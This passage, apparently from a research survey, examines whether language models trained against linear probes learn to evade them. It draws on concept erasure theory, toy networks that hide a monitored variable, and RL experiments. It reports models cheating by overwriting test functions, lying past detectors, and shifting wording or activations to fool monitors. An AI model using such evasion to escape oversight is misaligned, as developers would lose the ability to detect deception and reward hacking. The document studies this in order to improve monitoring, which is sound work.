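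So a fixed probe's failure after training is weak evidence of evasion unless it is compared with a run that leaves the probe out of the loss. The shift the ETH and Tübingen team saw is stronger evidence than most such failures, because it went directly against the probe's weights within a few steps, and there is no reason to expect ordinary drift to go in that direction. Wehner and Fritz did run that comparison, and the penalty itself lowered the old probe's AUROC by only about 0.03.

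## Whether a model can hide a concept from every linear detector

Fresh linear probes still worked on the language models that the ETH Zurich and Tübingen team trained against updated detectors. But each run lasted only 50 steps, and stronger optimization pressure might make fresh probes fail too. The exact condition for this is known, and very small networks came close to meeting it in two experiments.

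### Equal averages

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same in every class. They call a concept that meets this condition linearly guarded. For harmfulness it means that

average of h over harmful requests = average of h over benign requests

A constant guess ignores the activation. If 30% of requests are harmful, the best constant guess gives every request a 30% probability of being harmful. A probe beats this guess only if its average loss is lower. The theorem covers convex losses, where the loss at the average of two scores is never higher than the average of the losses at those scores. The logistic regression loss and the hinge loss are both convex.

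Suppose first that every class has the same average activation. Because a probe's score is a weighted sum, its average score over a class equals its score on the class's average activation. If the loss is convex, variation in the scores around their average can raise the expected loss but never lower it, by Jensen's inequality. A probe therefore does no better on the real activations than it would if each one were replaced by its class average. Since those averages are equal, the probe would then give every request the same score, so it can do no better than a constant prediction.

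Now suppose the averages differ. Start logistic regression at the best constant guess, with every weight at zero, and let p be the share of harmful requests. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

−p(1 − p) × (harmful average − benign average)

This is not zero, so a small step in the direction of the difference of the averages lowers the loss, and a probe can do better than the constant guess. In the earlier example, the averages are (3, 0, 4) and (1, 1, 4), so the step goes along (2, −1, 0), the weights of the difference-of-averages probe.

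Shifting all activations by the same amount doesn't change the gap between the average activations with and without the concept. Rotating them changes the gap's direction but not its size. To defeat every new probe, training has to close the gap in every dimension of the activation.

Even then, the theorem guarantees slightly less than it seems to, because it covers convex losses, and neither accuracy nor AUROC is one. Suppose that along one direction every benign request has the value 0, nine harmful requests in ten have the value +1, and the tenth has −9. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression predicts the same probability for every request. But using the raw value as a score gives an AUROC of 0.9. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the best-fitting logistic probe on data with equal averages has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on that data, though some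 other linear score might still rank the examples well. It adds that averages which match on one dataset may differ on another.

### Hidden from probes but not from the network

Four points are enough to show that equal averages need not remove any information. Let each activation have two numbers:

| Class | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Benign | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

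This is the XOR problem, short for "exclusive or". A request is harmful when the two numbers have the same sign and benign when the signs differ, so neither number means anything without the other. No weighted sum helps either. If one harmful request has a score of s, the other has −s, and the same goes for the benign ones. The harmful request therefore ranks higher exactly as often as it ranks lower, and every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. (A threshold can still get three of the four right, by flagging only requests where the numbers add up to more than 1.)

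A non-linear reader can tell the classes apart without error by multiplying the two numbers, which gives 1 for harmful requests and −1 for benign ones. Two neurons can also separate the classes, because the sum of the two numbers is +2 or −2 for harmful requests and 0 for benign ones. This is the toy case from the discussion of the obfuscation tax.

A concept can be hidden from every linear probe at one layer and still affect the answer, because the network's later layers are non-linear and can use it. Keeping it hidden in those later layers is harder. Some interpretability researchers expect language models to compute combinations of features, such as XOR, by default because later computations can use them, and to represent the results as new directions, which linear probes could detect.

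### One direction or many

A concept spread over hundreds of directions sounds much harder to hide than one confined to a single direction. The first estimates of how many directions carry a concept were high. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which removes a concept from a set of vectors in rounds. Each round fits a linear classifier for the concept, then deletes from every vector the component along the classifier's weights, which makes that classifier useless. The process repeats on what is left until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

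They tried it on gender in GloVe, a set of word vectors with 300 dimensions. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate 7,500 words with male associations from 7,500 with female ones. Ten rounds reduced its accuracy to 54.4%, and 35 rounds reduced it to 49.3%. Deleting ten directions chosen by hand instead, such as "he" minus "she", only reduced it to 80.7%. They used far more rounds for short biographies, up to 300 when the vectors came from the language model BERT. They concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of directions carried gender.

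Two papers revised this. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, deleted only the direction between the two class averages. On the same word vectors, this lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, which the iterative method needed 14 rounds to match. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searched directly for the deletion that most damages the best linear classifier. Their results on the BERT vectors for biographies were as follows.

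| Directions deleted | Method | Accuracy at predicting gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.3% |
| 1 | Iterative projection | 99.0% |
| 100 | Iterative projection | 53.2% |
| 1 | Direct search | 52.5% |
| Guessing the more common gender | | 53.5% |

The iterative method needs so many rounds because each round deletes the direction of a classifier's weights, which usually isn't the direction of the gap between the class averages. The two differ because a good classifier relies most on the numbers with the least noise. Suppose the averages of two classes differ by (2, 2), and the first number has a variance of 10 within each class while the second has a variance of 1. The best weights are then proportional to (0.2, 2). Deleting that direction shortens the gap from 2.83 to 1.79, and the next classifier can use the gap that remains. Deleting the direction (2, 2) closes the gap in one round.

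The theorem explains why deleting one dimension is enough for a concept with two classes. A concept with k classes requires deleting at most k − 1. Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from one layer of BERT. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common tag.

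Many different probes can therefore detect the same concept, but they all depend on one gap. Any probe whose weights are not at right angles to the gap picks up some of it, which is how Wehner and Fritz could fit ten working toxicity probes that pointed in quite different directions. A model under pressure to hide a concept at one layer has to remove the difference along only one direction, rather than the hundreds that the figures from iterative projection suggest.

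The word-vector evidence is weaker than the BERT evidence on this point. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues chose the male and female words by how far each vector pointed along the direction "he" minus "she", so the labels came from a single direction. The gender labels for the biographies came from outside the vectors.

Deleting the linear trace also left much information behind. A small neural network could still recover gender from the GloVe vectors with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of iterative projection, and with 81.6% accuracy after the single deletion by Haghighatkhah and colleagues. After the direct search, two kinds of non-linear classifier scored above 90%, but one of these, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, did no better than chance in the iterative experiment. These classifiers were also trained to recover the concept, whereas the later layers of a language model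 have weights that suit the old representation and would need further training to use what remains.

### Hiding in the whole dataset but not in its parts

A concept can be hidden from every linear detector across a whole dataset and still be easy for one to detect within part of it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues give the example of biographies in which a linear detector can't identify gender across the full set, but can when looking only at nurses. A developer may therefore succeed with a detector fitted to one kind of task where a general one fails.

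Suppose a model solves 100 hard and 100 easy coding problems, and cheats on 60 of the hard ones and 10 of the easy ones. Hard problems make up 60 of its 70 cheating answers, or 86%, but only 40 of its 130 honest ones, or 31%. Suppose also that, among problems of the same difficulty, cheating and honest answers have the same average activation. The gap over the whole dataset is then

(0.86 − 0.31) × (hard average − easy average)

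If cheating and honest answers have the same average within each level of difficulty, the overall gap closes only if the hard and easy averages are also equal, and then no linear probe could detect difficulty. A model that needs difficulty to stay linearly decodable can therefore close the overall gap only if cheating and honest answers differ within at least one level of difficulty. A developer who fits separate probes to hard and easy problems will then find the cheating.

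He and colleagues prove this for any two binary labels that are statistically associated. They also observed it in vectors from image models. In their hospital data, a chest tube was strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. After they erased the chest tube from the data as a whole, linear and non-linear classifiers applied to all the patients together predicted the tube worse than someone who knew only the diagnosis. However, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

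The method edits finished vectors and was designed to protect patients' privacy, so the result does not show how a language model would behave under training. It does show that hiding a concept from every linear detector is harder than a test with one newly trained probe on one mixed dataset would suggest. Deception probably varies with a task's topic and difficulty, both of which are useful for the model to represent.

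### Whether training can close the gap

Researchers erase concepts by computing the right edit and applying it. Belrose and colleagues left open whether training a model by gradient descent, under a constraint that keeps a concept linearly unreadable, would lead the model to store the concept in a purely non-linear form instead.

In an earlier experiment, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues trained BERT to predict professions from biographies while simultaneously training a classifier to predict gender from BERT's activations. They also trained BERT to make this classifier fail, and by the end its accuracy was close to chance. But new classifiers, fitted afterwards, recovered gender with 99% accuracy, compared with 97% after ordinary fine-tuning. This happened whether the classifier used in training was linear or a small neural network. BERT had probably learned to evade that particular classifier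 as it was updated, while gender remained easy to read from the activations. A low score from a detector updated during training is therefore poor evidence that a concept has become unreadable. Testing that requires a new probe, fitted after training.

In 2026 a researcher on an AI safety forum tested a toy network that could do well only by hiding the concept. The network resembles a transformer without attention or normalisation, and has 12 blocks of 16 neurons each, connected by a 64-dimensional residual stream. It receives 32 ordinary inputs and one hidden variable, which stands for something a developer would want to monitor, such as deception. For each ordinary input, it must produce a number that depends on both that input and the hidden variable.

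A logistic probe reads the residual stream after the second block. The first two blocks have only 32 neurons between them, too few to compute all the outputs exactly, so the network has to carry the hidden variable past the probe to do the task well. A network that used the variable in the first two blocks and then dropped it could not get its task loss below about 0.02.

Training minimised the task loss plus a penalty on the probe's score. The researcher refitted the probe every two steps, so neither a shift nor a rotation could keep the score down.

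The trained network reached a task loss of about 0.007, well below what it could have achieved without the variable. Yet a new logistic probe at the second block had an AUROC of only 0.62, even though its task was easier than that of the probe used in training because its two classes were further apart. A difference-of-averages probe also failed.

The variable became readable again in later layers. Logistic probes regained their accuracy within a few layers, and difference-of-averages probes were nearly perfect by the late layers. From the fourth layer, adding the difference-of-averages direction to the activations reliably changed the network's output, so the network was using the variable as well as representing it. A developer would have found the variable by checking every layer instead of only the one used in training.

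Penalising several layers at once gave a worse trade-off between doing the task and hiding the variable. Anthropic's model Claude also found a solution for the researcher, by calculation instead of training, that defeats probes at several layers if they are at least two blocks apart. The variable is linearly decodable between those layers, so a probe after every block would catch this particular solution.

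In preliminary runs with wider networks, other layers and other penalty weights, the network also sometimes hid the variable, though the training often needed tuning.

Pereverzev (2026), in *One axis and two features*, got a similar outcome in a small text classifier that detects eight simple properties of a sentence, such as whether it mentions a food or a country. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, supplied one version of the classifier as a puzzle. In that version, linear probes at one layer detected seven of the properties almost perfectly but had an AUROC of 0.49 for "country", while a non-linear probe scored 0.99. Pereverzev then trained a new classifier against a linear detector for "country" that kept learning during the training. Afterwards, a linear probe scored 0.52 and a non-linear one 0.97, and the classifier was still at least 94.9% accurate on every property.

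The non-linear scores are encouraging for developers because a probe only slightly more complex than a linear one found what the linear one missed. Such probes may not always work, though. Belrose and colleagues note that, in the worst case, a concept could be stored in something like encrypted form, which no practical detector could read. A network that must decode the concept itself within a few layers is much less able to hide it this way.

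### From toy networks to language models

Gradient descent can therefore come close to hiding a concept from newly trained linear probes at one layer, even when the probe used in training adapts as the model changes. How far this applies to language models is less clear.

Both small networks had to keep the concept. The toy network needed the hidden variable for its task, and Pereverzev's classifier had to report whether a country was mentioned. Neither could avoid detection by behaving differently and still do its task. The researcher who built the toy network leaves for future work the question of what would happen if the network could also solve the task in a harder but acceptable way. The language models in the harmfulness experiments had an easier option, since they could lower the score by no longer writing harmful answers.

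The toy network also learned to do its task and hide the concept together, from the start. In a language model, the concept is already linearly decodable, and removing that linear signal would disrupt every computation that relies on it. But a language model has far more spare neurons, and attention lets it store the concept at other tokens. Greater size could make hiding easier once training has produced a way to do it.

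None of the language-model studies described here came close to the toy result. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.62 corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between the class averages. The largest fall in the harmfulness experiments, from 0.88 to 0.84, corresponds to the gap shrinking from about 1.7 to 1.4 standard deviations. Most of the gap remained, although those runs also applied much less pressure than the toy experiment did.

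A closer test would train a language model on a task that requires the concept, such as spotting lies in other people's statements, and penalise it throughout training for representing lying in a way that a linear probe can decode. If new probes at every layer still worked after thousands of refits, the toy result would seem to be due to its small scale. If they failed while the model could still spot lies, developers could no longer rely on fitting a new linear probe after training.

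## Whether using the detector as a reward leads to the same evasion

In the harmfulness experiments, the gradient passed through the probe, but it does not when a developer uses the probe's score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Nanda lists these as separate techniques in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. People disagree about whether leaving out this gradient prevents evasion or only slows it down.

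### The part of the gradient that usual practice drops

Let π(y) be the probability that a model gives the answer y to some prompt, and r(y) the reward for that answer. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(y) r(y)

summed over all possible answers. If the reward includes a probe score computed from the model's own activations, π(y) and r(y) both depend on the model's weights. The product rule then gives

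∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇r(y)

Nobody can list every possible answer, so training works with a sample that the model writes. Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), each sum is an average over such samples:

∇J = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇r(y)]

The reweighting term, E[r(y) ∇log π(y)], makes each sampled answer more likely in proportion to its reward. The probe-gradient term, E[∇r(y)], changes the model's weights so that the same answers would get a higher reward, which it does by moving the activations that the probe reads.

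Standard reinforcement learning computes only the reweighting term. For most rewards, this gives the exact gradient. For example, once the model has written its code, the result of a test on that code no longer depends on the model's weights. If the reward comes from a probe that reads the model in training, the gradient is only approximate because it omits the probe-gradient term. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model instead, that term is zero and the gradient is exact.

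An exact rotation of the residual stream doesn't change the probability of any answer y, so ∇log π(y) is zero in that direction. The reweighting term therefore never pushes the model towards a rotation, no matter how much that rotation would lower the probe's scores. The same is true of a shift that later layers cancel exactly.

Defenders of probe rewards on AI safety forums argue that the reward changes which answers the model gives, but does not favour giving the same answer with different activations. This is true within a single training step, because the model always computes the same activations for the same text. Two answers to a prompt can therefore get different scores only if their wording differs.

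Over many steps the argument is weaker. The answers and the activations depend on the same weights, so an update that changes what the model writes also changes its activations for text it would have written anyway. If that happens to lower the probe's scores for cheating answers, the penalty stops applying to them and they receive more reward. Critics therefore expect reinforcement learning to reach the same result as training through the probe, only later. One commenter expects reinforcement learning to be worse, because a gradient through one probe will probably break only that probe, while evasion learned from rewards may also work on others.

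### Whether honesty gets reinforced first

Suppose a model writes 32 answers to a coding problem, and half of them cheat. A probe flags 15 of the 16 cheating answers and one of the 16 honest ones. Unflagged answers get a reward of 1 and flagged ones get 0, so the average reward is 0.5. Training programs usually make an answer more likely if its reward is above its group's average.

| Answers | Number | Reward | Reward minus average |
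|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, not flagged | 15 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Honest, flagged | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Cheating, flagged | 15 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Cheating, not flagged | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |

Of the 16 answers that training reinforces, 15 are honest. The honest answers receive a total push of +7 and the cheating ones −7. Reinforcement learning can only select among the answers the model already gives, and nearly all the differences in score come from whether an answer cheats. Defenders conclude that an accurate probe will make a model honest well before the probe's flaws matter.

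The example leaves out the reward for completing the task. Suppose an answer earns 1 for passing the tests and loses 1 if the probe flags it. Every cheating answer passes, but the problem is hard and only two of the 16 honest answers do. Neither of those two is flagged, but one other honest answer is, so the honest answers earn a total of 2 − 1 = 1. The cheating answers also earn a total of 1, because each flagged one earns 0 and the one the probe misses earns 1. The probe is as accurate as before, but honest answers no longer earn more on average than cheating ones, and the undetected cheating answer earns 16 times as much as the average honest answer.

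If the probe misses an answer because of a random error, it will mostly catch similar answers later. If it misses the answer because of the wording, training makes that wording more common, and the probe will miss the new answers too.

Critics add that long training will find even very rare undetected lies. One critic supposes that one answer in 10,000 is an undetected lie, a rate the critic considers unrealistically good for a probe. A run of 400 steps with 256 answers per step produces 102,400 answers, so about ten would be undetected lies. If each step then raised the odds of lying undetected rather than telling the truth by 10%, the two would be equally common after about 97 steps. The critic also points out that reinforcement learning already teaches models to solve problems that the starting model would not solve in 10,000 attempts.

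Undetected lies become more common only if they earn more reward than honest answers. If both earn the same, the reward doesn't favour the lies, and a KL penalty may keep them rare if the original model rarely wrote them. So the outcome again depends on how good the honest alternative is, as in the earlier comparison.

### Reading the score from the original model

Prasad and colleagues made the probe-gradient term exactly zero by using a frozen copy. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model, to deal with false claims in its own long answers to factual questions. One probe picks out the claims, and another estimates how likely each is to be false. When the estimate is high, the model must choose whether to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, supply the reward. All four probes use attention, so they are not linear.

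The researchers fitted the probes to labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. To discourage strange text that happens to score well, they multiplied the probe's score by the original model's grades for legibility and for staying on topic. Training lasted 360 steps.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unprompted. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, which made its later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. With the same probes and its own inserted corrections, the untrained model's later claims improved by 25 points. Much of the 58% therefore comes from using the probes as monitors while the model runs, and the rest from training on them.

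The trained model showed little sign of evasion. It made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer. When the researchers used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, the choices were equally good whether they ran the probes on the original model or the trained one.

In Goodfire's announcement of the work, Prasad and colleagues conclude that changing behaviour was "far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't support that comparison, because the model would have gained no reward by changing its representations. It does show that 360 steps of reinforcement learning don't necessarily break a probe as a side effect. In the paper itself, Prasad and colleagues are more careful and acknowledge that further optimization might lead to evasion.

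A frozen copy protects only against disguised activations. The model can still find text that scores higher than it should, as it can with an ordinary reward model.

Cundy and Gleave observed this kind of evasion with their linear lie detector. Before training, they ran it on dataset answers, using the original model's activations, and a reward model learned to imitate the resulting preferences. Changing its activations alone would not have raised the reward of the model being trained, so the runs that ended in lying must have evaded the detector through text. This was possible because the detector relied partly on an answer's wording. With a very weak KL penalty, the lies converged on a single template of cautious phrases about "initial reports", while at the default penalty they were varied and fluent.

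In the run where 93% of answers were lies, almost all the lies scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. Training had lowered the scores only far enough to get below the threshold. A developer could have caught many of these lies by lowering the threshold, but this would have caused more false alarms.

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, deception after reinforcement learning jumped to over 85% when the detector caught less than about 75% of lies. With training on fixed pairs of answers, deception rose only gradually as the detector caught fewer lies. The most accurate detectors worked partly because the reward model failed to learn from the few lies they missed. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model direct access to the true rewards during its own training, deception was generally higher at the same detection rate.

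This protection may weaken in larger models, which learn from fewer examples. But larger models also make lie detectors more accurate, and tests on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, fixed pairs where possible, a strong KL penalty and a separate monitor not used in training. They doubt that a strong KL penalty is practical for frontier models, because developers of reasoning models keep weakening it.

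### A correctness probe as the only reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) tested a very accurate linear probe as a reward in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project for a Stanford course. The reward experiments use one small model with 500 million parameters. The model plays Countdown, combining three or four numbers into an equation that reaches a target, and a program checks the result.

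The probe uses the activations at the end of the model's reasoning to predict whether the answer is right, with an AUROC of 0.98. It was useful as long as nobody trained the model on its predictions. Using it to choose among 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy by 12 points.

The students then used the probe's estimate as the only reward for 100 steps. The estimate rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy measured by the checking program fell from 0.57 to 0.32. The two stayed fairly close for about the first 30 steps. In a second run, which started from a less trained model, accuracy began to fall almost at once.

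The probe had learned to recognise the style of a correct solution. The students counted seven features of that style, such as "step by step" and verification words. In the original model's answers, these features had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness, and 15% of answers had at least three of them. After the second run, every answer had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the model gave the wrong answer (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

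Training went wrong within 100 steps, even though the detector's AUROC of 0.98 suggested conditions as favourable as those in the 32-answer example. This probably happened because the model had no easy way to earn the reward honestly. It could easily write in a more methodical style, but it could not choose to be better at arithmetic. In the hallucination experiment, the model could earn the reward honestly by retracting a claim it was unsure of.

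The students computed the score with a copy of the model that they reloaded from the latest checkpoint every round, so changes in the model's representations could also have affected later rewards. They report that the probe's direction gained some influence on the answers. After training, accuracy was 8 points higher when they added this direction to the activations than when they added a random one, compared with 2 points higher before training. On 97 test problems, 8 points is about eight answers, which is too few to be convincing, though the change in style is much clearer.

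Multiplying the probe's estimate by the checking program's score kept accuracy from collapsing, because it capped the reward for a wrong answer at 0.1. But a developer who has a reliable checking program has much less need for a probe. Accuracy also did not collapse in another run, where the probe only chose which four of eight answers to train on and the checking program supplied the reward.

### Penalising a probe that reads the model in training

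A probe that reads the current model is the harder test, because changes in the model's representations can raise its reward even though no gradient pushes for them directly. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that reward alone can lead a model to evade some detectors but not others.

*Steering RL Training* (2025), a project that Nanda and Josh Engels advised, set up a coding task with a loophole. Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, wrote solutions to programming problems, and the prompt named the function that would test them. The model could replace the tests by defining its own function with that name. Before training, it did this, or tried to, in 0.09% of answers. When trained without a monitor, it discovered the loophole within about 100 steps in every run, and the trained models cheated in 79% of answers.

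The project then fitted a linear probe to examples of cheating on this task and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the probe flagged an answer. The penalty was as large as the reward for a correct solution, and no gradient passed through the probe. None of the three runs contained more than three cheating answers, even though the probe classified only 80% of answers correctly during training.

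*Steering RL Training* also compared the probe with an artificial monitor that used the true labels but mislabeled a random 10% of answers. The model learned to cheat in one of the three runs with this monitor. The probe may have done better because it reacts to something that comes before cheating, but the project didn't test this, and three runs are too few to rank the monitors. There were also some signs of evasion. Across all the monitors, in runs where the model learned to cheat, accuracy at spotting it fell by about 16 points from the start to the end of training.

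*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a larger follow-up, had a less favourable result. It ran each condition ten times and doubled training to 400 steps. Its probe, a small network with attention, was fitted to data from outside the task and read the activations of the model being trained. With the same kind of penalty, the model learned to cheat in most runs.

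They measured evasion through text and through representations separately. To isolate the text, they ran the trained model's answers through the original model and checked whether the probe still flagged them. To isolate the representations, they compared the probe's scores for the same answer in the two models. In every run, the model first evaded the probe through text. Once cheating was common, the representations shifted as well, and the trained model's scores averaged 0.24 lower than the original model's on a scale from 0 to 1.

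The defenders' argument about actions holds for a single update but does not predict the result of a long run. A likely reason that evasion follows cheating is that once nearly every answer in a group cheats and passes, they all earn the same task reward. The probe's penalty is then the only difference in their rewards, so it determines the whole update. The training program also rescales differences within each group, so even a small difference has a large effect.

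The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The probe in *Steering RL Training* had been fitted with examples from the task itself. When Wong and colleagues fitted a probe that way, using examples from three runs without a monitor, it suppressed cheating too. Repeating those three runs with the probe produced no cheating and no shift in its scores for the same text. In seven new runs, with the training problems in different orders, the probe still suppressed cheating, but its scores for the same text fell by 0.32, which means the model had become harder for the probe to read. *Steering RL Training* did not measure such shifts, so they may have occurred in its successful runs.

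### Penalties, screening and random errors

Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed cheating more effectively. They also tended to shift the representations more, though that correlation was weak (−0.24). At the strongest setting, the penalty grew with the probe's score, up to twice the reward for a correct solution, and in 40% of runs the model ended up writing only wrong answers.

Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which drops flagged answers from training without penalising them, and the representations did not shift at all. The screened runs involved the same kind of training, so ordinary drift is unlikely to have caused the shift under penalties. Screened answers contribute nothing to the reweighting term, whereas a penalty pushes the model away from every flagged answer, which may change the activations behind those answers.

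Screening does not remove the incentive to cheat undetected, and some screened runs still learned to cheat through text. In *Steering RL Training*, one of the three runs screened with the linear probe also did so, while none of the penalized runs did. A developer may therefore have to choose between suppressing more cheating and keeping the probe readable.

The best evidence that wording matters more than accuracy comes from monitors with random errors. In the coding task, an answer earned 0.5 for code that compiled and 3 for passing the tests, with a penalty of 3 if the monitor flagged it. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a cheating answer earns on average

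0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt passes about 35% of the time and gets wrongly flagged 10% of the time, so it earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The model earns more reward by being honest, and it cannot improve its chances of cheating undetected because the artificial monitor's errors follow no pattern. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real probes and language-model judges whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. The real monitors made systematic errors that the model could learn to exploit.

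Making it easier to succeed honestly also reduced cheating. When Wong and colleagues mixed in easier problems, the model learned to cheat in 60% of runs without a monitor, compared with 100% on the hard set.

They tested probes on two other tasks. In a medical chat, where the reward partly favoured agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, the simple penalty had no effect. Screening with a lower threshold and easier questions cut such agreement by 22 points, to about the level of a model trained without that incentive. In the other task, the model wrote short biographies and was rewarded for including more facts, so it invented some. The simple penalty failed again, and the improved version reduced invention by only 9 points. The probe caught 68% of the bad answers in its fitting data but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. By contrast, the reward in the work by Prasad and colleagues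 did not favour making things up.

There is some support for the commenter who expected that evasion learned from rewards would spread to other detectors. After a model was trained against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%. All four judges read the text, so they may make the same mistakes. The result is therefore little evidence about whether a shift in activations that fools one probe also fools others.

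## How large the measured costs are

Bailey and colleagues found an obfuscation tax on one complex task, writing SQL code, which is too little evidence to tell how large the tax usually is. Broader figures come from an older line of research, in which researchers delete a concept from a model's activations and measure how much worse the model gets.

### Erasing a concept at every layer

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues proved that linear probes fail when the class averages are equal. They also erased a concept from whole language models. They chose part of speech (noun, verb and so on), which a model plausibly needs to predict the next word. Their procedure, concept scrubbing, starts at the first layer. It makes the smallest edit to the activations that equalizes the class averages, runs the edited activations through the layer, and repeats the process on the output. Edits computed separately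 on the untouched model might not work together, because each one changes the activations that later layers receive.

The results are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode a byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. As a control, the researchers erased the same number of randomly chosen dimensions. The last column gives the score of a predictor that uses only how common each token is, without any context.

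| Model | Unedited | Random dimensions erased | Part of speech erased | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

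After scrubbing, LLaMA 7B needed two and a half times as many bits. Random erasure did almost no damage except in the smallest model, so the damage from scrubbing came from losing the particular directions it removed. These results are from 2023, and the models are now far behind the best, but they are still the clearest demonstration that a language model can depend heavily on information a linear probe can read.

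Erasing part of speech at a single layer did much less harm. In 12-layer BERT, accuracy changed only mildly when Belrose and colleagues edited any one layer before the eighth, and the largest drop came from editing layer 11. This fits the earlier argument that hiding a concept from detectors at many layers should do more harm than hiding it at just one.

### How the estimates shrank

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced single-layer erasure in *Amnesic Probing*. They erased grammatical concepts from BERT's final activations, which feed its word-prediction step, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The word was left visible in the input, so BERT's normal accuracy was 94%. The drop after erasure was very large, but they used iterative projection, which deletes many more directions than necessary. To erase grammatical role (such as subject or object), they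 deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test with the more precise method.

| Concept erased | Directions deleted, 2020 | Accuracy, 2020 | Directions deleted, 2025 | Accuracy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 7.1% | 41 | 86.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 12.3% | 45 | 71.0% |
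| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 61.9% | 12 | 90.2% |

On the same model and task, the apparent accuracy loss from removing grammatical role fell from 87 points with the old method to 7 with the newer one. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the old method, deleting random directions did even more damage than deleting the same number of supposedly relevant ones, for both grammatical role and the finer parts of speech. Most of the original loss for grammatical role therefore came from the method's imprecision. With the newer method, random deletion left accuracy at about 94%, so the smaller losses are more believable.

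Erasing a concept does not always hurt a model's performance. A linear probe could detect whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. When Elazar and colleagues removed that information from BERT's last layer, BERT predicted words slightly better. They suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries at an earlier layer and no longer needs them by the last. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much performance a model would lose by hiding the concept at that layer.

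Averages can also hide where accuracy is lost. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech cut accuracy on determiners, such as "the", by 68 points but left accuracy on verbs unchanged.

Part of speech is also an unusually broad concept, relevant to nearly every word. Deception and harmfulness matter only in some texts, so erasing either one could leave a model almost as good at predicting ordinary prose. Belrose and colleagues asked for tests on narrower concepts, and *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes one. Erasing negation at layer 6 of BERT cut accuracy from 59% to 45.7% on a task where negation matters. But averaged over the deeper layers, the same erasure slightly improved accuracy, apparently because it removed some misleading similarities between sentences. The 13-point loss at layer 6 is therefore a poor estimate of how much negation matters to the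 model as a whole.

### Why erasure gives only a rough upper guide

Linear probes can't detect the concept in a scrubbed model's edited activations. The best model that hides the concept from such probes performs at least as well as the scrubbed model, so the performance lost through erasure is an upper bound on how much a model must lose to evade them.

This upper bound can be very loose. Scrubbed Pythia 6.9B scored 3.57 bits. A model that ignored its input and predicted tokens by their frequency would score 2.66, and it would contain no part-of-speech information for a probe to find. At least 0.91 of the 2.93 bits that scrubbing added were therefore unnecessary for hiding anything.

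The main reason is that nobody trained the erased model to compensate. Its later layers' weights still suit the old activations, and those layers can go wrong in two ways when the activations change. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls these deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that a later layer uses. In spoofing, the replacement value causes errors in later layers because it either resembles a different input or is inconsistent with the rest of the activation in a way that never occurred in training.

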